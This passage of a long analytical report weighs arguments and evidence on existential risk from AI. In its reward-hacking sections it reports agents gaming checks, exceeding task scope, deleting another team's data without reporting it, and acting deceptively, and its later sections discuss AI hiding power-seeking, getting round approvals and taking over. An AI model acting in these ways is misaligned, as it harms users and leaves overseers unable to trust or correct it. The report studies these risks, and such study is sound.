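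Thorstad accepts the mathematics but has three objections to using it as an argument for catastrophe. One is that "power" in the theorem is only an agent's ability to get what it wants. An agent that wants to save the whales or benefit humanity also does better with more options. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

Thorstad's second objection is a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the off state in the example above with a network of ninety harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep. Once the agent enters this network, it can never leave. By the same reasoning as before, about nine goals in ten would favour Dreamland, so teaching AI systems about it would solve the problem. Thorstad has some sympathy with the reply that a clever agent would see all the sheep-counting as much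 the same. But anyone who gives that reply admits that the number of available states is little guide to what a clever agent would do.

I think pessimists should admit it, since their informal argument doesn't depend on the count. The pi machine would get no digits in any of the ninety states, so it would avoid Dreamland for the same reason it avoids shutdown.

But this version of the argument assumes an AI whose goal depends on what happens in the outside world and is never finished. Pessimists still have to show that AI systems would have goals like that.

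Gallow concedes a lot to the pessimists by assuming that a superintelligence will have desires and that they are a random draw from all possible desires. Such an AI is equally likely to prefer either of two options. When it has three or more options, Gallow finds weak biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires and having more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival or acquiring resources.

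The bias against chance shows how weak these effects can be. An option with one certain outcome is very good or very bad if the AI happens to love or hate that outcome. An option with four equally likely outcomes averages over four different desires, so it is less often the best or the worst. If desires follow a normal distribution, the spread in an option's value is proportional to

√(p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

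where each p is the probability of one possible outcome. This comes to 1 for the certain option and 1/2 for the option with four outcomes. If the AI has to choose between one certain option and two of the uncertain kind, it will pick the certain one about 40% of the time and each of the others about 30%. Nobody could forecast extinction from a difference of that size.

Gallow's assumption of random desires is open to challenge because it treats every outcome as unrelated to every other. Under it, an AI that wanted a world with a million digits of pi would be no more likely than any other AI to want one with a million and one. Real goals have more pattern than this, and an agent that wants more of something has a use for resources. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues in the opposite direction, that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, which would remove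 the only item on Bostrom's list that Gallow supports.

### Whether many bad goals make a bad goal likely

Pessimists often argue that only a tiny fraction of possible goals would be good for humans, so an AI's goals are unlikely to be among them. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued against this kind of reasoning in a 2024 essay, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They mainly disputed the claim that AI systems would probably learn to feign good behaviour during training.

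They point out that the same reasoning would prove that AI can't learn anything. For any set of training examples, far more of the programs that fit them would fail on new examples than succeed. Yet trained neural networks usually do well on new examples. Training does not pick at random from all the programs that fit, so the number of bad ones is weak evidence of how likely training is to produce one.

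Thorstad makes a similar point about people. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her instead. Listing more crimes the helper could have committed doesn't make the helper more likely to commit one.

Yudkowsky and Soares's answer doesn't depend on counting. They argue that different goals can produce the same behaviour during training, much as seeking sweetness and seeking energy led people to the same foods before sucralose existed. A superintelligence would have many options that were absent from its training, so small differences between its goals and the intended ones could start to matter a great deal.

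Thorstad describes a small-scale example of this, in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. In places with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. The agent could still use its skills in a new setting, but it used them for the wrong goal. So the success of neural networks on new examples, which Belrose and Pope rely on, doesn't guarantee that the networks have learned the right goal. In another small-scale case, the fault lay in the reward. An agent rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head.

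Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, whereas a language model has learned from text on nearly every subject, including ethics. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He also expects broader training to rule out more of the wrong goals. For example, an agent trained in rooms full of spare keys would have learned to go for the chests.

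Both points have some merit, but a model's answer to a question about ethics is weak evidence of what it will do in the middle of a task. Broader training also can't cover every situation. Developers can build a room full of keys, but they can't safely give an AI a real chance to take over the world and then correct it afterwards.

Belrose and Pope's objection therefore defeats the claim that disaster is likely simply because bad goals outnumber good ones, but it doesn't show that training produces good goals. Researchers can use existing models to partly test which goals training favours.

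### How often current models cheat

The most common test looks for reward hacking, in which an AI passes the checks on a task while violating the task's intent. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents do this on ordinary tasks. It runs each of 20 models through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the tasks private so that developers don't train on them.

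| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

In one scenario, the agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished the task without reporting the deletion. Gray Swan counts this as cheating because the agent crossed a boundary to reach its goal.

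The figures are imprecise. For Claude Opus 5.5, the margin of error runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its rank among its closest rivals is uncertain, though the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. Cheating is also hard to detect. Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that both human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable, and therefore plants loopholes in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one.

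Tests by AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, support the same conclusion. The institute counted an agent as cheating if it went outside the scope of a cybersecurity task or did something the rules prohibited. All five models cheated without being prompted to, and when asked about it afterwards they called their behaviour wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. One OpenAI model raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out anyway, as The Decoder reports in *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. This weakens Thorstad's argument from GPT-4o's good answers, because a model can evidently state a rule and break it in the same task. Testers have also seen some agents take unauthorised actions online and show signs of deception, as Stokel-Walker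 describes in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*.

This is good evidence that training doesn't reliably produce the goals developers intend, but not that the systems are hostile. The agent that deleted the file gained nothing from the other team's loss and probably didn't aim to cause it, so the case resembles, if anything, a very small version of Eden's anthill.

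Cheating also doesn't show that a model has a lasting goal of its own. Training rewards models for passing checks, so a model that cheats may only have learned to get past whatever check it faces, an aim that ends with the task. A model that pursued the same unintended aim across unrelated tasks, even when this lowered its score, would be better evidence of a lasting goal.

How much agents cheat also depends heavily on their surroundings. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six leading models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Behaviour that varies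 this much with what an agent has just seen looks more like imitation than the pursuit of a fixed goal.

But Vaid also found that after seeing an accepted cheat, agents cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for those that had seen an empty record. Faisal mentions Anthropic research published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misalignment. So a habit can spread beyond the task that produced it, which is one way a lasting, unintended goal could begin.

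### Learning from failure

Most technologies become safe through trial and error, as engineers find out why something broke and improve the next version. Sceptics expect the same with AI, and so far most of its failures have been small enough to learn from. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of AI agents misbehaving. About 79% of the incidents caused no real damage or a recoverable loss, and 3.4% caused irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, an AI classified them, and people can report only what they notice.

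The Gray Swan results show some signs of improvement. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, compared with 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These models differ in more than their release dates, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that developers can reduce bad behaviour at least somewhat.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people can learn from the failures of weak systems, but they object that developers can test a method of controlling AI only on systems that are unable to take over, while the method has to work on one that can. They compare this to launching a space probe. Engineers can test every part on the ground, but they can't go and fix the probe after launch, and probes have been lost to faults that no test revealed. If a superintelligence with the wrong goals took control, it would not let anyone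 try again.

Good behaviour in tests would not show that an AI shared human goals, because an AI with different goals would also behave well if it understood that it was still too weak to act on them. Penalising bad behaviour could make this problem worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that if seeking power often brings rewards, punishing it when people see it may teach a model to seek power discreetly. A fall in measured cheating could therefore mean that developers have removed the cause of the cheating, or only the kinds that their tests detect.

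The comparison with a space probe works best if a system suddenly goes from controllable to uncontrollable. Luuk breaks a fast catastrophe down into steps that must all happen within days or weeks. A superintelligent system has to exist, have the necessary knowledge or acquire it quickly, use that knowledge to gain control over the world, and then misuse that control. If it needs new physical inventions, slow experiments delay it. In Luuk's simulation, an agent that always chose the best idea still took 902 units of time when tests were slow, compared with 9.4 when they were fast.

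Required approvals also reduce a superintelligence's speed advantage. In the digital version of the simulation, a superintelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one, but only 2.8 times as fast when some steps needed authorisation, because greater intelligence doesn't shorten the wait for permission. This result holds only if nobody can get round the approvals, and a superintelligence might well try. Slow experiments would also offer little protection if a dangerous system already existed and only a narrow barrier kept the AI from using it.

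A slow catastrophe would give people time to correct mistakes, but only if they recognised them. Many accidents of increasing size could happen between today's deleted files and a loss of control. If these accidents happen openly, developers and governments will have repeated chances to learn, as they did with aircraft. If the most capable systems instead behave well until nobody can stop them, people will have learned only how to fix small failures. AISI warns that more capable models could find ways of cheating that are harder to detect and do more harm, so even a constant rate of cheating could become more dangerous over time.

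## How likely catastrophe is and what the experts disagree about

Each of the pessimists' five premises is open to serious doubt, but none is absurd, so the risk depends on how likely they are to all be true. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of catastrophe is about 33%, as the opening example showed, but it falls to about 3% if each has a 50% chance.

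Neither set of numbers is extreme. One person finds every premise fairly likely and the other is undecided about all of them, yet their conclusions differ tenfold. An average probability of about 55% per premise gives a 5% chance of catastrophe, 63% gives 10% and 79% gives 30%. People whose estimates of catastrophe differ widely may therefore disagree only modestly about each premise.

Each probability must also assume that the earlier premises are true, which is easy to forget. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that AI will far surpass humans. They think AI could take power in 75% of the futures where that happens and in 5% of those where it doesn't, which makes 40% overall. The probability that both premises are true is 50% of 75%, or 37.5%. Multiplying 50% by 40% would wrongly give 20%, because the 40% includes the futures in which AI doesn't far surpass humans.

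### Carlsmith's estimate

A prominent estimate of this kind comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022), first released in 2021 while Carlsmith worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would affect those plans. Carlsmith estimates how likely they are to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be.

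| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than safe ones, and still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of them seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
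| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. The two lowest figures concern alignment and correction. Carlsmith thought it would be very hard to give an AI exactly the right goals, but perhaps not so hard to stop it from seeking power in the situations it would actually meet. He also expected ordinary testing to expose many problems, unless a system was actively deceiving its testers. As for correction, a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far from the end of human control, and governments might respond to it with bans that would be unthinkable today. He points out that people have held back from cloning humans, and that fewer countries have nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950.

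Carlsmith did not trust the exact number. When he used low and high values for the steps, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised the overall figure to more than 10%.

AI progress since 2021 has made the first two steps look much more likely. Setting both to 100% and leaving the others unchanged gives an estimate of just under 10%. Rapid progress can raise the estimate further only if it also makes AI harder to align or leaves people less time to correct it. Carlsmith thought it could leave people less time, but his argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion, because an AI could meet his definition without having improved itself.

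### Long chains and vivid stories

Yudkowsky has criticised estimates like this for what he calls the "multiple stage fallacy". Part of the problem is that people rarely give anything a probability above about 90%. Someone who never goes higher can't reach an overall estimate above 59% with five steps, 35% with ten or 12% with twenty, however good the evidence is. A sceptic could therefore make almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps.

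A long chain can also leave out other routes to the same result. If three independent routes each have a 5% chance of leading to catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 14%. Carlsmith acknowledges this and calls his figure a lower bound. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking AI that doesn't fit his steps, and he leaves out other dangers, such as AI that puts the wrong people in power. The pessimists' five premises also leave out a route, because people could lose control to AI that never goes through an intelligence explosion.

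Some chains include alternative branches. In Luuk's, the AI can either start with the knowledge it needs or acquire it quickly, so the calculation should add the probabilities of those two branches before multiplying by the probabilities of the other steps.

The opposite complaint is that a vivid story makes catastrophe look too likely by hiding how many steps it needs. "An AI escapes and kills everyone with an engineered virus" sounds like a single event but requires six steps: the AI has to want this, get out, find someone to make the virus, design one that works, reach even the most isolated people and then keep its own power stations running. If each step has a 50% chance given the ones before, the story has less than a 2% chance of coming true. Adding detail would make it easier to picture but less likely. Carlsmith has a similar doubt about his own argument, which strikes him as "a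 very specific way things could go".

Pessimists can answer that the virus is only an illustration. Yudkowsky and Soares use their comparison with a chess program to show that someone can predict who will win without predicting the moves. If an AI that failed to make a virus could succeed in some other way, the virus doesn't belong in the chain. But the chain should include machines that supply electricity, because an AI would need them to survive without people in every version of the story. Critics will get a probability that is far too low if they multiply together the details of an illustration, while leaving out the steps common to every version will give pessimists one that is far too high.

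### What researchers and forecasters expect

The best-known evidence on expert opinion comes from Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues. They gave different wordings to randomly chosen groups:

| Outcome | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
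| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, because humans can't control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| The long-run effect of AI that outperforms people at every task is extremely bad, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

The second question was about extinction caused by failure to control AI, which is only one way AI could cause extinction, so its answers should have been lower than those to the first. Instead, its median was twice as high, at 10% rather than 5%. This is only slight evidence that a vivid story raised people's estimates. Many people answered with round numbers, so the median doubled even though the share giving at least 10% rose only from 47% to 51%.

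The median also doesn't show how widely the answers varied. On the first question, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70% (Kauk 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

The researchers also assessed individual premises. One argument holds that technical progress would become more than ten times faster within five years if AI did nearly all research. The median researcher gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. But the researchers gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of first outperforming them at every task, and a 60% chance that it would be within thirty years. Of eleven traits that at least some leading AI systems might have by 2043, taking actions to gain power was the only one with a median below an even chance.

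AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey says the group repeated it in 2024, but the results were still unpublished in October 2025. The 2023 figures therefore reflect what researchers thought before most of the progress covered in this report.

Professional forecasters have been less worried. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity that included 88 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. Grace and colleagues report that the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. These figures are not directly comparable with the survey's 5%, which also covers futures in which people survive but lose control.

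The institute later set up a panel of experts to question repeatedly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in 2025 the panel's median expert expected AI's effects by 2040 to be comparable to those of a "technology of the century". That would be an enormous change, but it's much closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with electricity than to a singularity.

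Some people at the leading companies are far more pessimistic. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports this estimate and two higher ones. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%, with no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Because Hubinger's figure covers only ten years and only extinction, it is much more alarming than the survey's median, even if the two numbers look close.

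### Why these numbers are weak evidence

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01%, for LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Such lists combine answers to different questions. The estimate listed for Dario Amodei of Anthropic is 10–25%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes him giving that as the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which could include disasters from which humanity would recover.

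The word "catastrophic" can cover much less than that. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, counted a loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic. Hurricane Katrina cost $160 billion, by the figure Carlsmith uses. The experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 10% for 18 of 24 AI risks if current practices continued.

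Small changes in wording can also change the answers a great deal. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The two events should be close together, but the forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116.

In one experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, the effect was far larger. Researchers first told people how unlikely some other events are (the odds of dying from a lightning strike, for example, are about 1 in 300,000), then asked for the odds of extinction in the same "1 in X" form. Their answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people who gave percentages. A change of that size would turn a 5% risk into about 1 in 20 million. AI Impacts replies that nobody seems to have repeated the result,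 and that people who really mean a tiny fraction of a percent would more naturally write 0% or 1% than 5%. That is a fair defence of the survey's median, but the experiment still shows that some people have no stable number in mind.

Survey results may also be skewed by who chooses to answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a slightly altered version of the survey's first question. People who go to such events are probably more worried than most. Others may decline to answer because they object to the survey itself. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions assumed the pessimists' point of view, according to Scientific American's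 *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

Only 15% of the researchers invited took part, so the sample may be biased. But AI Impacts has good evidence that the 5% median didn't result from worried researchers being more likely to respond. The invitation didn't mention risk, about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, and those who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else. However, this last result also means that many of the answers came from people with no considered view.

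Building AI also takes different knowledge from predicting its effects, and nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction. Even on narrower questions about AI, experts disagree widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a 2025 survey about the chance that by 2040 AI will have solved a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put the chance at around 81% or more, and another quarter put it at around 30% or less.

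Published forecasts can mislead even when the experts answer carefully. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict what share of panellists would say, in 2030, that AI had progressed rapidly. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as the probability of rapid progress. It later corrected the wording, according to an update to *Introducing LEAP*.

Kauk put the survey's first question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. This is a much narrower range than the researchers' answers, but Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, including published polls. Human experts also read one another's estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had made their estimates independently.

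The surveys show that some people who work on AI take the danger seriously, but their results are far too unstable to establish whether the true risk is closer to 1% or 20%.

### Whether this is a Pascal's wager

Richards and colleagues accuse pessimists of relying on a version of Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God because nonbelievers risk eternal damnation. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the argument works however unlikely it is that God exists. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, it will likewise outweigh every other problem, even if the chance of it is negligible.

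Richards and colleagues add that people don't really accept this reasoning. Someone who took Pascal's wager literally would give up family and politics to become a monk, and someone who took the AI version literally might want to bomb data centres. Most AI researchers carry on with their work, which Richards and colleagues take as a sign that these researchers, at some level, consider extinction a distant possibility.

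The obvious reply is that the probabilities pessimists claim are not tiny. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people means 400 million expected deaths, without assuming an infinite loss. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% means about 30 million. People routinely insure their homes against fires that are less likely than that, so if the chance of catastrophe is a few percent, taking it seriously is ordinary caution.

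Researchers' behaviour is also poor evidence of what they believe. They may keep working on AI because they need the salary or think that someone less careful would replace them. A large minority work in the field even though they think slower progress would be better. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers what pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower one, 27% the current one and 39% a faster one.

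Richards and colleagues give separate reasons for thinking extinction very unlikely, mainly that AI depends on human industry. If they are right, pessimists can no longer say the probability is substantial. The charge therefore depends on the dispute about the premises and can't settle it. It is fair against anyone who says that even a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction should take priority because trillions of people might live in the future.

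Their point about limited attention also still holds. Governments can pass only so many laws, and Richards and colleagues note that societies spend little on deflecting asteroids because they have more pressing problems. A large expected loss doesn't mean that a particular law would reduce it. To compare a law against rogue AI with one against AI-assisted fraud, a government would need to know how much harm each would prevent, and almost nobody has a good estimate for rogue AI.

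### What divides the two sides

Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which small groups of sceptical and pessimistic experts worked together to find out why they disagreed. After months of structured discussion, their views had barely converged. This suggests that they didn't disagree because one side had missed some evidence, since a long discussion should then have brought them closer together. They disagreed mainly about how AI would develop and what effects it would have, and much less about morality.

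Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Why They Disagree* without bringing anyone together. They analysed what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show, said about AI between April 2018 and March 2026. Language models summarised each guest's remarks and broke the arguments into premises and conclusions. The arguments about existential risk contained 87 optimistic conclusions, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral.

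The models then compared every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different person. This made 9,182 pairs, and the models judged the two conclusions incompatible in 82% of them. Next, they looked for the premises on which each pair clashed. They labeled a clash a root difference unless settling another clash would also settle it.

| Kind of premise | Share of root differences | Share expected from how often it appears |
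|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current or past facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Facts were the most common kind of premise, but the two sides seldom disagreed about them. They disagreed about forecasts more than twice as often as expected.

One of the pairs is LeCun and Yampolskiy, who are at opposite ends of the list of named estimates. LeCun expects AI to be made safe as jet engines were, through decades of refinement. Yampolskiy thinks that keeping a superintelligence under control forever is as impossible as building a perpetual motion machine. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable. Koçak and colleagues trace their dispute to three underlying questions: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether well-behaved AIs could contain a rogue one, and whether past success in countering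 new technologies is any guide when the first failure could be final.

The sample consists of guests on one technology podcast. They don't represent AI researchers, let alone the public, and they may not give their real reasons in an interview. The 9,182 pairs also come from only 193 conclusions, so they provide much less evidence than 9,182 independent pairs would. Koçak and colleagues allow for this in their margins of error, and causal claims and forecasts are still clearly over-represented.

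Relying on language models is a more serious weakness. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. But they compared the arguments with summaries also written by language models. They also didn't check the later steps that produced the percentages, in which the models decided where two arguments clashed and what kind of clash it was. The boundary between a forecast and a causal claim is also blurred. "AI will improve gradually" is a forecast and "gradual improvement gives engineers time to add safeguards" is a causal claim, but most people who believe one will use it to support the other.

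Values are especially easy to miss because speakers often leave them unstated. The models had to infer about 42% of the value premises across all the topics in the study. Koçak and colleagues reply that their method looks for unstated premises, and that the adversarial collaboration reached the same result even though its participants had months to uncover hidden values. This makes it unlikely that the two sides disagree mainly about whether extinction would be bad. But two people who agree that extinction would be terrible and has a 5% chance of happening can still disagree about whether curing diseases sooner is worth the risk.

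Disagreements about forecasts should be easier to settle than disagreements about values, because forecasts can be checked against what happens. Evidence about whether AI is improving gradually is already coming in, including METR's assessment of Anthropic. It is much harder to test whether people could recover from losing control to a superintelligence, because an experiment that gave a clear answer could itself cause a catastrophe.

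## Why people hold the pessimistic view and whether that counts against it

When a disagreement lasts through months of discussion, as it did at the Forecasting Research Institute, people begin to suspect that their opponents' stated reasons aren't their real ones. Critics have suggested that pessimists watch too much science fiction, crave an apocalypse, are gloomy or stand to make money.

A reason is something a person offers in support of a belief, and a cause is whatever made the person believe it. The two can be the same, as when someone thinks a bridge is unsafe because an engineer pointed out a crack. But someone else may think so because of a childhood accident and still talk about cracks when asked. The pessimists' reasons are their five premises. A debunking explanation describes the causes of their belief and is meant to show that they would hold it whether or not it was true.

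### Stories about machines

The investor Marc Andreessen partly blames culture in a 2023 essay for his firm, a16z. He argues that the fear of being destroyed by our own inventions runs from the Greek myth of Prometheus, through Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, to the *Terminator* films. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, finds echoes of Isaac Asimov's robot stories and of HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, says that engineers, philosophers and novelists use words such as "autonomy" in different senses. An engineer may call a system autonomous because it runs without supervision, while the public imagines a machine with a will of its own.

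None of the three offers data, and very little exists. Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) surveyed 159 Americans for *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity* and found almost no earlier studies focused on the singularity. They suggest films may encourage fear of it, but they didn't ask participants what they had watched.

Critics also suspect that people fear AI because they see human motives in it. The closest thing to a test of this is *Suspicious of AI?*, which found that people who see AI as autonomous are more likely to believe conspiracy theories about it. But believing a conspiracy theory is different from expecting a catastrophe, and seeing AI as autonomous is no longer obviously a mistake now that companies sell AI agents.

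Fiction and forecasts have influenced each other. Vinge wrote both. Good advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001*, which came out three years after Good's paper on ultraintelligent machines, so the paper's argument may have influenced HAL, the film's computer, which supposedly inspired the argument. The pessimists also describe an indifferent machine, unlike most of those in films. Films could still have made a strange conclusion feel familiar and therefore easier to accept, but this is conjecture.

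### The likeness to prophecy

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that popular books by AI and robotics researchers follow the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. In both, a flawed world is about to give way to a perfect one, where people will have new and better bodies. Andreessen calls concern about AI risk a cult and thinks it has all the marks of millenarianism, the belief that a coming upheaval will transform society and reward the faithful.

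Geraci's pattern fits Kurzweil much better than Yudkowsky. Fisher and Severini list several critics who accuse Kurzweil of arguing religiously, and mention that he replied "Not yet" when asked in a documentary whether God exists. The pessimists' version lacks the reward, because Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to kill everyone, including those who predicted it.

Their view may still offer some consolation, since they think the future will probably be wonderful if humanity doesn't wipe itself out. Matthew Billet, a psychologist who studies beliefs about the end of the world, told DW that people can tolerate distressing threats better if they believe that their actions matter and that a utopia will follow.

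But a belief's resemblance to prophecy doesn't explain why people hold it. Every warning that civilisation could soon end sounds somewhat like prophecy, including well-founded warnings about nuclear war. Critics need evidence that religious habits of thought lead people to pessimism about AI.

Coelho and colleagues found that more religious participants expected somewhat worse consequences from the singularity, but the correlation was weak (0.21, or about 4% of the variation). Neither religiosity nor political orientation was significantly linked to fear of the singularity. These results don't test Geraci's idea very well, because an atheist can absorb an apocalyptic pattern from the surrounding culture.

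In a larger study led by Billet and described in UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?*, about a third of 1,409 religiously diverse Americans agreed that the world would end in their lifetime. Those who thought the end was near and that humans would cause it saw more danger in global threats, including technological ones, and supported more extreme action against them. Those who thought divine forces were in control were less likely to support prevention. A general sense of approaching doom could therefore make people more receptive to warnings about AI. But the influence could also run the other way, since anyone who becomes convinced that AI will soon kill everybody will also agree that the end is near and that humans will cause it.

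Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues made a different religious charge in 2012. They compared belief in the singularity to fideism, the view that faith doesn't need support from reason, because they could find no good argument for the singularity. They did not conclude that it would never happen. Their criticism is about the arguments, so it has to be reassessed as the evidence changes. In 2012 nobody could measure how much AI was speeding up AI research, but METR now tries to. The charge is more plausible against confident claims about how a superintelligence would behave, because nobody has observed one.

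### Gloom and fear of change

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, is one of the best-known people to warn of extinction. Fisher and Severini report that he attributes the difference between optimists and pessimists to mood rather than technical disagreement, and his own concern to being "mildly depressed".

A lasting temperament can't by itself explain a change of mind. Hinton spent decades developing neural networks, worked at Google from 2013 and left in May 2023 over his fears about AI. If he was mildly depressed throughout, something else must have changed his mind. I. J. Good also went from hope in 1965 to dread in 1998. Mood could more easily explain how much weight someone gives an argument they already find plausible. Carlsmith's estimate, for example, varied partly with his mood.

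*Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a June 2023 survey of 402 Americans by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano. Lonelier and more neurotic people tended to be more pessimistic about AI's large-scale effects, while people who were more agreeable, more socially confident or more familiar with technology tended to be more optimistic. Most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world."

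This is some evidence that temperament matters, but it doesn't establish whether the temperament or the pessimism came first. A lonely person may be more inclined to distrust AI, or may have more reason to expect AI to make life worse. The study is also weak evidence about committed pessimists, since most of its participants didn't share their view, and ordinary survey participants have rarely spent years studying the arguments.

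In *Are you just pessimistic?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the charge of pessimism by saying they consider themselves much more enthusiastic than the average person about nuclear power, genetic engineering, biotechnology and many other technologies. They also expect they are somewhat less worried than most people about nuclear war and the worst climate scenarios. Even on AI, they believe humanity can stop in time, and that with much longer to prepare it could put itself in a good position to build a superintelligence safely.

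If this self-description is accurate, it's good evidence that the pessimism doesn't come from general gloominess, which should make a person pessimistic about many subjects. The pessimism could still have a cause specific to AI. Someone who has warned about one danger for twenty years has a reputation tied to it and may find it hard to conclude that the danger was small.

Yudkowsky and Soares also object to treating the dispute as a contest between cheerful and gloomy stories. Suppose someone predicts that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all purple. A writer could invent hundreds of stories that end this way, but the prediction would be no more likely, because it is far too specific. They think good outcomes from superintelligence are similarly specific. They are right that counting stories proves nothing, but their opponents dispute that good outcomes are so specific,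 since training doesn't give an AI random goals.

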